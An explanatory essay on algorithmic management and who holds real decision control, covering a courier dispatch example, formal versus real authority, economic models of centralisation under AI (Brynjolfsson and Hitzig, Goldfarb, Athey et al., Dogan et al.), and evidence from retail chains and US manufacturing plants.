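# Algorithmic coordination of work and resources, and who holds decision-making control

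## Algorithms that assign work, and what decision control means

Algorithmic management means using software, with or without artificial intelligence, to do some or all of the instructing, monitoring and evaluating of workers that human managers used to do. Examples include a ride-hailing app that offers a driver the next passenger, a program that draws up a shop's weekly shifts from sales forecasts, and a handheld scanner that directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf. Many such programs are also coordinating systems, which match tasks, people or resources to one another across many places at once.

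The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015, when Min Kyung Lee and colleagues used it to describe how Uber and Lyft managed drivers without a conventional employment relationship. Scholars and policymakers have not agreed on a definition, as Riso, Adăscăliței and Oosterwijk (2025) note in *Implications of algorithmic management for work, employment and social dialogue*. Baiocco, Fernandez-Macias and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, define it as the use of computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour input in an organisation, which covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms. Riso and colleagues also interpret the term broadly, including simple if-then rules as well as systems that learn from data. That seems right for a question about power, because a fixed rule can take a choice away from a shift supervisor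 as completely as a learning system can.

People worried about who would make such choices long before the platforms existed. In 1958 Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that computers would recentralize management, with top executives taking back decisions that had passed to middle managers. Later research did not settle whether they were right. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a paper in *Management Science*, describes thirty years of inconsistent findings. Some people blamed information technology for the job cuts at large American firms since the early 1980s, while earlier research had indicated that it increased the number of middle managers. Headcount is also a poor measure of who controls decisions, since a firm can keep all its supervisors and leave them nothing to decide.

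Decision control can be divided into three questions. The first is who holds the decision right, the recognised entitlement to make a given choice, such as who works which shift. The second is who makes that choice in practice. The third is how many people or organisations make such choices, since one office may have all the control or a thousand dispatchers may each have a little.

### What the software does

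Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research on workplace algorithms and found six mechanisms by which employers use them to control work. They took their scheme from Richard Edwards, who argued in 1979 that employers get the behaviour they want by directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. In their scheme, employers use algorithms to direct workers by restricting and recommending, evaluate them by recording and rating, and discipline them by replacing and rewarding.

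Restricting means the software shows only certain information and allows only certain actions. Food-delivery platforms show riders only some of the available shifts and orders, and the riders do not fully know what the platform has left out. Upwork, a freelance marketplace, hid the profiles of freelancers who had not worked for thirty days, so clients could not find them.

Recommending means offering suggestions that steer the worker towards the choice the designer prefers. Crisis Text Line, a non-profit that connects people in crisis with volunteer counsellors, used machine learning to decide which messages counsellors should see first. The word "ibuprofen" was 16 times more likely than "suicide" to predict a need for emergency aid. The system therefore moved messages containing "ibuprofen" up the queue, which helped cut the response time for high-risk texters from 120 seconds to 39.

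An algorithmic recommendation can restrict workers in practice even when it formally leaves them free to choose. Kellogg and colleagues recount a study of a telecommunications company whose salespeople received algorithmic advice on which customers to pursue. The salespeople could not see what the advice was based on, it often contradicted their own judgement, and their pay depended on commission. They complied only superficially, and the employer eventually fired many of them. They had some discretion, meaning that they could choose differently from the recommendation, but they could lose their jobs for doing so.

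Evaluating workers begins with recording what they do. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021), a review of cases for the European Commission's research centre, describes Deliveroo riders in Berlin who received a notification whenever their phones' GPS indicated that they were not moving. Rating turns such records, or customers' opinions, into a score. In a study that Wood cites, hotel workers whose employers evaluated them through online reviews felt that every guest was their boss.

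Companies then use the scores to discipline workers, replacing those who do badly and rewarding those who do well. In at least one American Amazon warehouse, the system generated dismissals for low productivity without input from supervisors, although managers could intervene. Platforms direct more work to people who score well and keep the best shifts open to them. At another warehouse, workers received a text message on the morning of a shift confirming or cancelling it, depending on their productivity the day before. This combined work assignment, evaluation and discipline, which a supervisor might once have handled in separate conversations.

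### Two couriers and two orders

A small dispatch problem shows how an order can be assigned to a courier without anyone making that particular choice. Couriers A and B are free, and orders 1 and 2 are waiting. Courier A is 4 minutes from order 1 and 7 from order 2, while courier B is 5 minutes from order 1 and 12 from order 2.

A dispatcher who handles orders as they arrive would probably send A, the nearer courier, to order 1 and leave order 2 to B. That takes 4 + 12 = 16 minutes of travel, while sending A to order 2 and B to order 1 takes 7 + 5 = 12. A program that minimises total travel time will therefore send A to order 2, even though order 1 is nearer. This looks like a mistake to A, whose phone shows only one of the four travel times needed to see that it isn't.

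Now suppose the firm counts each of A's minutes three times, perhaps because A drives an expensive van or because the firm wants to keep A free for a favoured client.

| Assignment | Total, all minutes equal | Total, A's minutes count three times |
|---|---|---|
| A to order 1, B to order 2 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 12 + 12 = 24 |
| A to order 2, B to order 1 | 7 + 5 = 12 | 21 + 5 = 26 |

The assignment flips. If w is the weight on A's minutes, the two options tie when 4w + 12 = 7w + 5, which gives w = 7/3, or about 2.33. Below that weight A goes to order 2, and above it A goes to order 1. No one chose this assignment individually, but whoever set the weight at 3 rather than 2 decided it and every other case like it, possibly months earlier and without having heard of either courier.

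Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that algorithms have no purposes of their own, so someone must define their objectives. They add that the organisation chooses separately whether to carry out the software's output automatically. A's trip therefore depends on at least two human decisions: what the program should minimise, and whether anybody looks at the result before it reaches A's phone. In a working system, the weight might be recalculated every night from A's customer ratings. It is then harder to name the person who decided, although somebody chose to tie the weight to the ratings.

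### How far a manager can step in

Wood offers a scale for this, adapted from engineers' classification of self-driving vehicles. The lowest level is algorithmic assistance, where managers continuously use their own judgement to review, ignore or overrule the software's suggestions. The next is partial automation, where the software performs a managerial function without human input unless a manager chooses to intervene. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that direct, evaluate and discipline workers all at once, and divides these into three levels. This definition is narrower than the one adopted above.

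- In *conditional* algorithmic management the system runs until it asks for a manager, and the manager has to respond. The manager can also ignore or overrule it.
- In *high* algorithmic management the system can act without needing a manager, though a manager may still review a decision and reverse it.
- In *full* algorithmic management no manager could intervene even if they wanted to.

In the courier example, a conditional system would make the assignments and call a dispatcher when an order ran late. Foodora's app in Germany worked similarly, instructing riders to contact a dispatcher when a delivery took longer than the calculated time. A high system would run all day without the dispatcher, but she could still take A off order 2 if she disagreed with the assignment. A full system would give her no way to change it.

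Wood places Amazon and other logistics firms closest to the conditional level, since their systems need managers at critical moments. Uber, UberEATS, Deliveroo and Foodora come closer to the high level. According to Wood, the full level has no real examples and may never be practical without artificial general intelligence. Wood hedges these placements because they rest on case studies and on what outsiders could observe. Academic research had widely cited Uber as deactivating drivers automatically, but the company maintained that human managers reviewed the deactivations of its British drivers.

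The scale is limited because it sorts systems by what managers can do, which may differ from what they actually do. Dispatchers who overrule a "high" system every hour have more control than managers who press "accept" on every request from a "conditional" system.

### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. In their typical case, a subordinate looks into possible projects and proposes one to his superior. She can study the projects too, but doing so takes time and effort. If she learns the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he proposed. If she does not, he has real authority without formal authority, because she approves what he proposes. She does so because overruling him blindly might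 leave her with a worse project, and because their interests overlap enough to make his proposal tolerable.

In this account, the superior approves without checking because that is her best option given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole also identify conditions that shift control to subordinates while the superior keeps the formal right to decide. One is overload. A superior who oversees too many matters has little time to learn about each, so she approves many proposals she would have rejected had she understood them. Another is urgency, which leaves no time for a thorough investigation.

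Both conditions are common wherever software assigns work at scale. For example, a dispatcher who must approve 200 assignments an hour has 18 seconds for each. To know whether courier A should go to order 2, she would need the travel times of the other free couriers and the state of the other orders. The program has this information and she does not, so she will justifiably approve nearly every assignment.

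The parallel is imperfect because a dispatch program has no interests of its own. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate wants things for himself, such as an easier job or a better career, and trusting him is risky because his wishes may differ from his superior's. With a dispatch program, the wishes that matter are those of whoever set its objective, so a dispatcher who approves its assignments without checking them is in effect deferring to that person, whom she may never have met.

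Workers, too, can hold a decision right that is hard to use. Uber drivers may decline a trip, but the platform removed most of the information and time they would need to decide well. Wood gathers several studies of these limits. American drivers had about 15 seconds to respond, and the platform withheld the fare and the destination. British drivers had to accept 80% of the trips they were offered, and the app logged them out for ten minutes if they did not accept one.

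Human approval of every decision therefore shows who has formal authority, but does not settle who is in control. British and European data protection authorities, in guidance that Wood quotes, ask that reviewers have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, weigh other factors, and not apply the system's output routinely. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions, and Riso and colleagues observe that this wording helps to stop firms from escaping the rules through nominal human involvement.

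A reviewer who approves most of a system's recommendations may still be reviewing them carefully, because a careful reviewer will agree with a good system most of the time. The best evidence of her authority is how she responds when the system is wrong. Reviewers have some real authority if they catch a fair share of the bad recommendations, however rarely they use it, and none if they approve good and bad alike. It also matters whether the reviewer knows anything that the system does not, how much time she has, and what happens to her when she overrides the system by departing from what it recommended or assigned.

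### Where control can go

A coordinating system can shift real authority from local managers, dispatchers or officials to headquarters, to an outside platform or supplier, or to the system itself. It may also leave that authority where it was, and each claim that authority has moved needs its own evidence.

Moving decisions from branches to headquarters is centralisation in the ordinary sense. Jarrahi and colleagues argue that algorithmic management can increase the control of management as a whole while reducing the power of individual managers, as one would expect if head office sets the targets and branches carry them out. Research on Amazon in Britain, which Wood cites, found that management there consisted of "executing decisions based on data analytics". Good evidence would compare who could change a schedule or a target in the same organisation before and after the software arrived.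 It would also show whether branches that used to differ start to make the same choices, and whether they all change together when head office changes a setting. An organisation chart is not enough, because a store manager who receives a schedule from head office and rewrites half of it every Monday still has real authority over shifts.

When an outside party supplies or runs the algorithm, decision control belongs to whoever controls the settings. On a labour platform this is fairly clearly the platform, which writes the rules under which drivers and customers meet. Jarrahi and colleagues report that standard organisations usually have to obtain their algorithmic systems from a third-party vendor, and in these cases it is less clear who has control. A firm that rents scheduling software but chooses its own weights keeps control of the decision. Control has moved to the supplier if the customer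 cannot see or change the weights, or if assignments shift after an update that nobody at the firm requested. Control can also be concentrated, meaning that few people or organisations make the decisions that affect many. If a hundred firms accept the same supplier's default weight on courier A's minutes, a single company has made the choice for all hundred, even though an observer inside any one of them would find no centralization.

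The claim that control has passed to the system itself is the hardest to establish, because somebody always defined the objective. People often infer it when nobody on the spot can explain an assignment. Kellogg and colleagues list three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque: its owner keeps it secret, the people it affects lack the technical knowledge to follow it, or it learned from data in a way that even specialists cannot fully interpret. Secrecy implies that the owner knows how the algorithm works, and specialists elsewhere may understand a system that workers do not, so in both cases headquarters or the supplier may still hold control. Only the third reason supports the idea that no person effectively directs the system, and it is not enough alone, since people who cannot explain an output can still watch the results, change the objective or switch the program off. One would also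 have to show that nobody chose or foresaw the pattern of decisions, and that those entitled to correct it failed to do so when it went wrong.

Breakdowns can show how much workers depend on an algorithm. Amazon stocked large warehouses using chaotic storage, in which an algorithm assigned shelves by available space rather than product type. When the algorithm failed, Kellogg and colleagues report, workers had no way to find the items. They no longer had the knowledge to do the task by hand. The workers depended completely on the system, but the company still had control because it had chosen the method and could have chosen another.

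## Economic models of who should decide

One database held all the relevant facts, so Amazon could run a warehouse in which no worker knew where things were. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could run a whole economy this way. Economists who ask whether AI will centralize decisions still begin with his argument.

Hayek was answering economists who believed that a planning board could direct production. He thought experts might well gather scientific knowledge in one place, but that much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers and an estate agent who knows of short-lived opportunities. This knowledge cannot reach a central office as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location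 or quality, and those differences may be what matters for the decision. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

The man on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices gave him enough information. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and thousands of users economise on it without knowing why. There are two ways to combine dispersed knowledge. Local people can pass what they know to the centre, or they can receive the little they need to coordinate their plans with everyone else's. Hayek thought only the second would work, but software can carry information in both directions.

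He also made a qualification that later writers tend to omit. In his view, a person's local knowledge is useful only if the decisions that depend on it are left to him "or are made with his active coöperation". The second condition allows a headquarters to make the decisions after consulting him.

### A headquarters and two cafés

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what remains of Hayek's argument if AI can collect and use local knowledge. They consider transformative AI, meaning systems that can do all the cognitive work people can do, so their results do not directly apply to shift-scheduling software.

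One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Contracts between them are incomplete, which means that the parties cannot foresee everything that might happen and so cannot write down every useful effort in advance. No contract can specify how well a manager should learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. The model then has three stages:

1. The three parties agree on who owns the cafés.
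2. Each party puts in effort at its own expense.
3. The business earns money, and the parties divide it.

The parties divide the gains from working together by the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. Each party receives the average of what it adds by joining the business, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time. The two managers cannot do business with each other unless headquarters has also joined.

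Ownership affects how hard each party works because it determines what each could earn without the others. If talks break down, a manager who owns her café can run it alone, while a manager who owns nothing would have nothing to fall back on. The better her fallback, the more of the gain from her effort she can expect to keep, and the harder she works. All three parties work less than would be best for the business because each bears the full burden of its own effort but keeps only part of the gain. An arrangement that makes everyone work harder therefore raises the total gain.

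The result depends on two parameters. The coordination multiplier, λ ≥ 1, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when headquarters brings both cafés to the partnership rather than only hers. The local autonomy parameter, α, is the share, between 0 and 1, of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters.

Suppose a little more effort by one manager is worth 60 when she works with headquarters and only her own café is involved. If α is 0.2, the same effort is worth 12 when she works alone. In one sixth of the possible orders she arrives when headquarters is there and the other manager is not. In half of them headquarters has yet to arrive, so she is on her own. In the remaining third she arrives last, and then ownership makes no difference because all the cafés are already in the business. Her incentive, leaving out that last part, is:

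- 60/6 + 12/2 = 16 if she owns her café
- 60λ/6 = 10λ if headquarters owns both

The two are equal when λ is 1.6, and in general when λ = 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so above this threshold all three parties work harder under central ownership. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's first proposition is that central ownership produces the larger total surplus above this threshold.

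The condition is sufficient for central ownership to be better, but not necessary. At λ = 1.5, which is below the threshold, the manager's incentive under central ownership is 15 rather than 16, so she works a little less. But headquarters works harder, and its extra effort might be worth more than the effort she withholds. Failing to meet the condition therefore does not prove that a firm's managers should own anything.

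λ matters in the model because ownership changes the parties' bargaining positions and, through these, their earlier effort. Central ownership does not improve coordination on the day, since the three parties always end up working together with both cafés in use, whoever owns them. The proposition also does not depend on the more familiar advantages of a centre that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention, such as needing fewer lines of communication. Ten cafés need 10 links to a headquarters, but 90 if each must send information to every other.

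Ownership is also only a proxy for the decision rights at issue in most workplaces. A store manager employed by a chain does not own the ovens, and scheduling software can take away her shift decisions without any change in ownership. The model fits franchises and independent contractors best, and applies to employees more by analogy.

### Knowledge that can travel

The second proposition puts Hayek's argument into the same model. Each café is now worthless without a piece of local knowledge. If managers cannot pass this knowledge on, a headquarters that owns both cafés but has the cooperation of only one manager gains nothing from the second café. In the example, the manager's incentive is then 60/6 = 10 under central ownership and still 16 if she owns her café. Headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

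According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, AI removes this obstacle by making local knowledge transferable. It makes existing records easier to search, extracts know-how from records of skilled people's work, such as transcripts of their conversations, and finds patterns that no person knew. Once the knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own both the knowledge and the café, and the condition from the first proposition applies again.

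In the model, information is either fully transferable or not transferable at all, but in most workplaces it is partly transferable. A café can send its hourly sales to headquarters, but probably not the manager's sense of which two employees should never share a shift, unless somebody writes it down or a system infers it from the rota. Within the same café, the first proposition may then hold for ordering milk and the second for staffing.

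Even if all knowledge could travel, headquarters might be unable to handle it. The third proposition therefore assumes N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. Only these benefit from coordination. If the cafés are alike, central ownership wins when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the second bracket is 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.244, and the threshold depends on K as follows.

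| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ above which central ownership certainly wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

Doubling headquarters' capacity halves the threshold. A chain with a λ of 1.6 would meet the condition once headquarters could handle eight of its ten cafés. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise K, since models can take in more text at once, work faster and look up facts in very large collections. The condition is only sufficient, so a falling threshold means that central ownership is *certain* to be better in more cases, but it does not show that local ownership was better before.

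For this formula, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig make the strong assumption that, with ten cafés, a partial group benefits from coordination only under central ownership. With two cafés, managers who own them still get the full benefit when everybody takes part, but if only nine of the ten independent owners worked through headquarters, they would gain nothing from one another. In practice, independent owners do gain from such arrangements, which is why buying cooperatives exist.

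Suppose instead that any two or more cafés working with headquarters get the multiplier, whoever owns them, and that headquarters can process all ten. Central ownership then strengthens a manager's incentive only in the orderings where headquarters comes first and she comes second, which are 1 in 110. This adds (λ − 1)/110 to her incentive, while giving up her café removes α/2. The condition becomes λ > 1 + 55α, or λ > 12 when α is 0.2. The thresholds in the table are therefore a poor guide to where any actual firm stands, although the direction of K's effect seems right.

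### Knowledge that leaves headquarters

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the chapter, Goldfarb accepts that AI may centralize power but gives three reasons why it could decentralize it.

His first is about where the hard-to-transfer knowledge is. In a franchise, much of it is marketing and supply chain expertise at headquarters, while the manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could therefore give franchisees headquarters' knowledge, and they might then manage without headquarters. A restaurant owner could forecast demand and plan stock in ways that once required a large company.

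Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that the logic can lead to this result, but reply that the centre will still have the advantage where α is low and λ is high. This reply is weaker than it looks, because AI may also change α. A restaurant owner who can forecast demand without the franchiser is by definition more autonomous. In the ten-café example, if AI raises K from 8 to 10 and α from 0.2 to about 0.45, the threshold stays at 1.56. If K instead rises from 5 to 10, no increase in α can offset the change, since even full autonomy (α = 1) gives a threshold of only 2.22. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI changes K or α more, and neither side offers a measurement.

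Goldfarb's second reason is that AI gives individuals abilities that used to belong to organisations. In an innovation challenge he cites, individuals working with AI matched teams working without it. He also points to Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which supplies software for online shops. Both give small sellers sophisticated tools for logistics, payments and analytics, but the sellers still make their own business decisions.

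A marketplace with thousands of independent sellers is a good counterexample to the idea that coordination requires central ownership. It is a less convincing example of dispersed control, because the sellers decide what to stock but the marketplace operator decides how to rank them and what to charge them. Control over ranking and fees can be highly concentrated even though no headquarters has taken over any seller's decisions.

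Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and mobile phones did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, and he sees no specific reason in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter why more powerful systems should spread less. He adds that this spread depends on competition among developers and on regulators allowing open models. Wide access would help local managers, but it would not give them the data that larger firms hold. A café owner and a chain may subscribe to the same AI, but only the chain can give it the sales records of 500 cafés.

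Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee, and the two sides interpret this prediction in opposite ways. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention it as a further step towards centralization, while Goldfarb says it could equally be radical decentralization. Both interpretations are possible because centralization can be measured within a company or across the economy. Such a company would be completely centralized, since one person would make every decision. But many such companies might take business from a few giants, and decisions across the economy would then be spread among more people than before.

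Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list forces that work against centralization. People may remain better at reading faces, handling rare cases with little data, and judging unusual tastes. Distance causes delays, so a Mars rover has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. An AI system on the spot may also need the authority to deal with unforeseen events. Competition law can stop firms from merging, privacy law can stop them from pooling data, and rules in medicine or finance can require a human decision. People may also want a human judge or pilot.

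They expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though not necessarily at a steady pace, since local decisions have advantages in turbulent times. This is most plausible for exceptions due to limits on AI's ability, because their premise of transformative AI already removes most of those limits. But legislators can keep legal limits in place however good the technology becomes, though a law that requires a human decision gives the human only formal authority.

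### Who gains, and who at headquarters decides

All three propositions rank arrangements by total surplus, which can rise while managers become worse off. The example below illustrates this with invented figures for the two-café chain, leaving out the cost of effort.

| | Managers own the cafés | Headquarters owns the cafés |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings of all three together | 120 | 132 |
| Earnings of headquarters and one manager | 48 | 78 |
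| Earnings of one manager alone | 20 | 0 |
| Earnings of headquarters alone | 0 | 42 |
| Shapley share of each manager | 42 | 24 |
| Shapley share of headquarters | 36 | 84 |

Central ownership adds 12 to the total, but each manager loses 18 because she no longer has a café to fall back on and headquarters can now earn something without her. In the model, the parties choose the ownership arrangement together at the start, so headquarters, which gains 48, could compensate the managers for the total of 36 they lose. Managers usually have no such negotiation when their employer installs new software. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralization may weaken people's bargaining power and their reasons for acquiring skills.

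The model also does not specify who makes the decisions at headquarters, which it treats as a single party whose capacity K grows as AI improves. The surplus is the same whether executives study the plans for all ten cafés or approve whatever a program proposes. If K grows because the program does the processing, the executives may have as little real authority as the dispatcher with 18 seconds per assignment. A proof that headquarters should own the cafés would therefore not show whether anyone there directs them.

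### Leaving people in charge to keep them attentive

In the café model, a manager who loses her café makes less effort to learn about her customers. A similar concern can lead a firm to leave decisions with people even when it has a better AI. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a principal, such as the owner of a firm, who can give the final say to either a human agent or an AI. The AI's choices match the principal's wishes more closely. The agent can find out how good each option is, but she has less reason to make the effort if the AI will decide anyway.

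Suppose an AI picks the right job candidate in 80% of cases. A manager does worse than that if she does not study the applications, but gets 96% right if she studies them carefully, even allowing for her personal preferences. If the AI has the final say, she does not study them, and the firm gets 80% right. If she has the final say, she might study half the cases and follow the AI in the rest, for an average of 88%. In that case the firm does better by giving her the final say, even though the AI is more accurate than she is when she has not studied the applications.

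Now suppose the firm improves the AI to 84%. The manager trusts it more and studies only a quarter of the cases. The average is then 0.25 × 96 + 0.75 × 84 = 87%, so hiring is slightly worse even though the AI is better. In an article for Stanford's business school, Miller (2020) reports that, in the model, improving an AI can harm a firm if people respond by making less effort. A principal who wants effort from the agent is therefore more likely to give her authority and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

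Athey and her co-authors distinguish four kinds of AI according to who has the final say and how the AI affects human effort. Miller describes them as follows:

- *Replacement* AI decides by itself and is good enough to need no human help.
- *Unreliable* AI also decides, but fails often enough that people stay alert and correct it.
- *Augmentation* AI advises a person who decides, for example by ranking loan applications, without destroying her motivation.
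- *Antagonistic* AI also leaves the decision to a person, but its default choices are ones she dislikes, so she works harder in order to change them.

The antagonistic case seems odd but follows from the same reasoning. Suppose a manager prefers to hire people who resemble her. An AI trained on her past decisions would reproduce that preference, and she could accept its suggestions without reading the applications. An unbiased AI would suggest other candidates, which would give her a reason to read every application and argue for her favourites. The firm would get a more diligent manager, but her bias would still affect who is hired. Letting the AI overrule her would reduce the bias, but the firm would lose the extra diligence.

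All of this depends on how strongly effort responds to authority, which a theoretical model cannot establish. A manager might study applications thoroughly even without the final say, because she has to work with whoever gets the job. The authority also has to be genuine, since few people would investigate much if they risked their jobs by using their right to decide, as the telecommunications salespeople did. A firm that wants the benefit Athey and her co-authors describe has to accept that the person will sometimes wrongly override the AI.

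### Making local knowledge matter less

Automation can also change who decides without moving any knowledge to headquarters. Dogan, Jacquillat and Yildirim (2024), in *Strategic automation and decision-making authority*, model a firm with two divisions, using a car maker as their example. One division makes petrol cars, an established product, under steady conditions. The other develops electric cars, and its prospects are uncertain. Someone has to decide how far to favour the new product.

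The established division does best when this decision, *d*, is 0. The new division does best when *d* equals θ, a measure of how much the market has changed, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Each division's chance of high productivity is 1 minus the square of the gap between *d* and that division's ideal decision. Only the new division's manager knows θ, but the principal knows that it averages one half.

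The manager can base his decision on θ, but he favors his own division, counting each dollar of the other division's profit as only a fraction *a* of a dollar. (Dogan and colleagues call this fraction α, but it is unrelated to the local autonomy parameter in the café model.) Without automation, the principal must either accept the manager's biased decision or make one herself without knowing θ. If she knew θ, she would set *d* at 0.5θ. A manager with *a* = 0.4 sets it at about 0.71θ, while the uninformed principal sets it at 0.25 whatever the market conditions.

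In the model, automation makes a division's output steadier because an automated task yields the same profit in good years and bad. The more tasks a firm automates in a division, the less that division depends on *d*. The principal has a limited capacity for automation, *z*, where *z* = 1 is enough to automate every task in one division. If she makes the decision herself, she uses all of it in the new division, where her ignorance does the most harm. If she delegates, she uses all of it in the established division to protect it from the manager's bias.

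Dogan and colleagues show that the principal should decide herself if *z* is at least 3 − 1/*a* and delegate otherwise.

| Weight the manager gives the other division (*a*) | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| One third or less | The principal, at any level of automation |
| Between one third and one half | The manager if *z* is below 3 − 1/*a*, the principal if it is above |
| One half or more | The manager, at any level of automation |

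In this model, more automation therefore never moves a decision down to the manager, and it moves a decision up only in the middle range. For *a* = 0.4, the decision moves up at *z* = 3 − 2.5 = 0.5. The expected losses from bad decisions show how this happens. They are measured in units of what a division without automation gains from high productivity.

| Automation capacity (*z*) | Loss if the principal decides | Loss if the manager decides |
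|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.208 | 0.197 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.0583 | 0.0590 |

Automation reduces both losses, but at first it reduces the loss from ignorance faster than the loss from bias. The differences are small. At *z* = 0.8, taking the decision away from the manager reduces the firm's loss by about 1%, and a modest cost of reorganising could easily outweigh that gain. With this value of *a*, the model predicts the direction of the change but gives little reason to expect firms to make it quickly.

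The manager loses authority here because the firm has automated tasks on the factory floor, which makes his knowledge less valuable. No machine or software has taken over his job or his decisions, and headquarters has learned nothing new.

Dogan and colleagues also let the manager report to the principal before she decides, which is close to the "active coöperation" in Hayek's sentence. She cannot check his reports and knows that he wants more for his division, so he can convey only roughly how much the market has changed. Even vague reports help her, which makes centralization more attractive. She now makes the decision herself at every level of automation if *a* is below 0.6, and delegates at every level only if *a* is above about 0.70. A manager with *a* = 0.55 always makes the decision in the basic model, but never does once he can send reports. More automation also makes the reports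 less informative, because it widens the disagreement between the manager and the principal.

Dogan and colleagues note that greater uncertainty, by contrast, makes the manager's knowledge more valuable, so the principal would need more automation before she gained by deciding alone. Hayek made a related point when he wrote that economic problems arise only from change.

### Predictions that data could refute

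Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They propose testing whether firms centralize decisions after adopting AI, and whether industries that use more AI become more concentrated or give local managers less autonomy. Changes in autonomy within firms that adopt AI would be better evidence than firm size or industry concentration, because firms grow and industries concentrate for many other reasons.

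The inequalities are harder to test than the broader claim. Because they are only sufficient conditions, a firm below the threshold is consistent with them whether it is centralized or decentralized. Only a firm that clearly exceeded the threshold and still did better under local ownership would count against the model, and a researcher would have to measure λ and α to identify one. The broader claim would be in doubt if firms moved their local knowledge into central systems, had much to gain from coordination, and still left as many decisions to their branches as before.

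Dogan and colleagues make the more unusual prediction that centralized firms should automate the divisions that face the most uncertainty, while decentralized firms should automate the steady ones. Researchers could test this with records of automation by division. The prediction that cheaper automation leads to centralization is harder to test, because in the model, firms with more internal conflict both buy more automation and centralize more. Automation and centralization would then be correlated even if automation had not changed who decides. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need a fall in the price of automation that was unrelated to a firm's internal politics.

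The central question in the model by Athey and her co-authors is whether people investigate less when an AI gets the final say, or when its advice improves. If they work just as hard, a firm does not need to withhold authority from a better AI to keep them investigating. There is little direct evidence on how organisations divide authority between people and AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which proposes a framework for designing workplaces around AI, found only nine pieces of direct evidence on decision authority in the research it collected.

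Researchers could test two of the models against each other by studying a chain that introduced one forecasting system in all its branches. If Brynjolfsson and Hitzig are right, headquarters should first take over the decisions that most affect other branches, such as how to divide scarce stock. If Athey and her co-authors are right, branch managers should keep the decisions they make much better after investigating, even where the system forecasts better than a manager who has not investigated.

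## Company records: does authority move to headquarters?

Some retail chains gave all their branches the same forecasting software. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain run from Utah, put computers in its shops. The manager typed in what kind of day it was, such as a school day or a holiday, and a program used the shop's past sales to work out how many cookies to bake each hour and when to mix the dough, which the manager would otherwise have decided from experience. The manager still ran the counter and dealt with customers.

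Walmart moved reordering decisions out of its shops. The company collects checkout records centrally, and its replenishment system uses them to work out when a shop needs more of an item and how many to send. Staff in a shop without such a system judge this by looking at the shelf.

Coordination explains central control better at Walmart than at Mrs. Fields. Walmart's shops share warehouses and lorries, so one shop's order affects what the others can get. A batch of cookies baked at one Mrs. Fields shop doesn't affect a shop in the next town. The cookie program is closer to what Goldfarb describes, since it gave the branches headquarters' knowledge of how to run a shop. But it gave them that knowledge as a daily plan, which leaves a manager less to decide than a manual would.

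Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that machine learning, applied to the detailed sales data at Walmart's Data Café in Bentonville, can now give head office the advantage the shopkeeper once had in knowing local details, such as a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Better information at head office doesn't by itself show that the shop has lost real authority, which also depends on whether its staff can change an order and what happens to them if they do.

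Researchers have used census returns, surveys of firms, job advertisements and online career profiles to study how common such changes are, because two famous chains are not enough to show this.

### More than 25,000 factories

Labro, Lang and Omartian (2023), in *Predictive analytics and centralization of authority*, used confidential US Census Bureau survey data on more than 25,000 manufacturing plants for 2010 and 2015 to examine whether plants that relied more on predictive analytics had less decision-making authority. Wladawsky-Berger (2021), in a blog post on a related study, quotes the survey's definition of predictive analytics: statistical models that forecast demand, production or staffing, for example. The law requires plants to answer the survey and 70.9% did, so the sample is far more representative than a voluntary survey would provide.

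The researchers measured delegation by how much discretion the plant had over decisions including hiring, promotion and pay, advertising, pricing and new products, and capital spending. According to the Kenan Institute's *Increased Use of Predictive Analytics Is Re-Shaping the Factory Floor*, a summary of an earlier version of the research, companies generally used the forecasts to take more control of these decisions. Headquarters could predict demand for a plant's products and adjust prices, advertising and the product range without asking the plant manager. It could also predict how many workers the plant would need, and so centralize hiring, promotion and pay.

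Labro and her co-authors also found that headquarters took more control over which data the plants gathered, and that plants spent less on managers' pay. The first finding seems more important. A plant manager who chooses what to measure can still decide what headquarters learns, like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model. If headquarters chooses, the manager loses some of the private knowledge behind his real authority.

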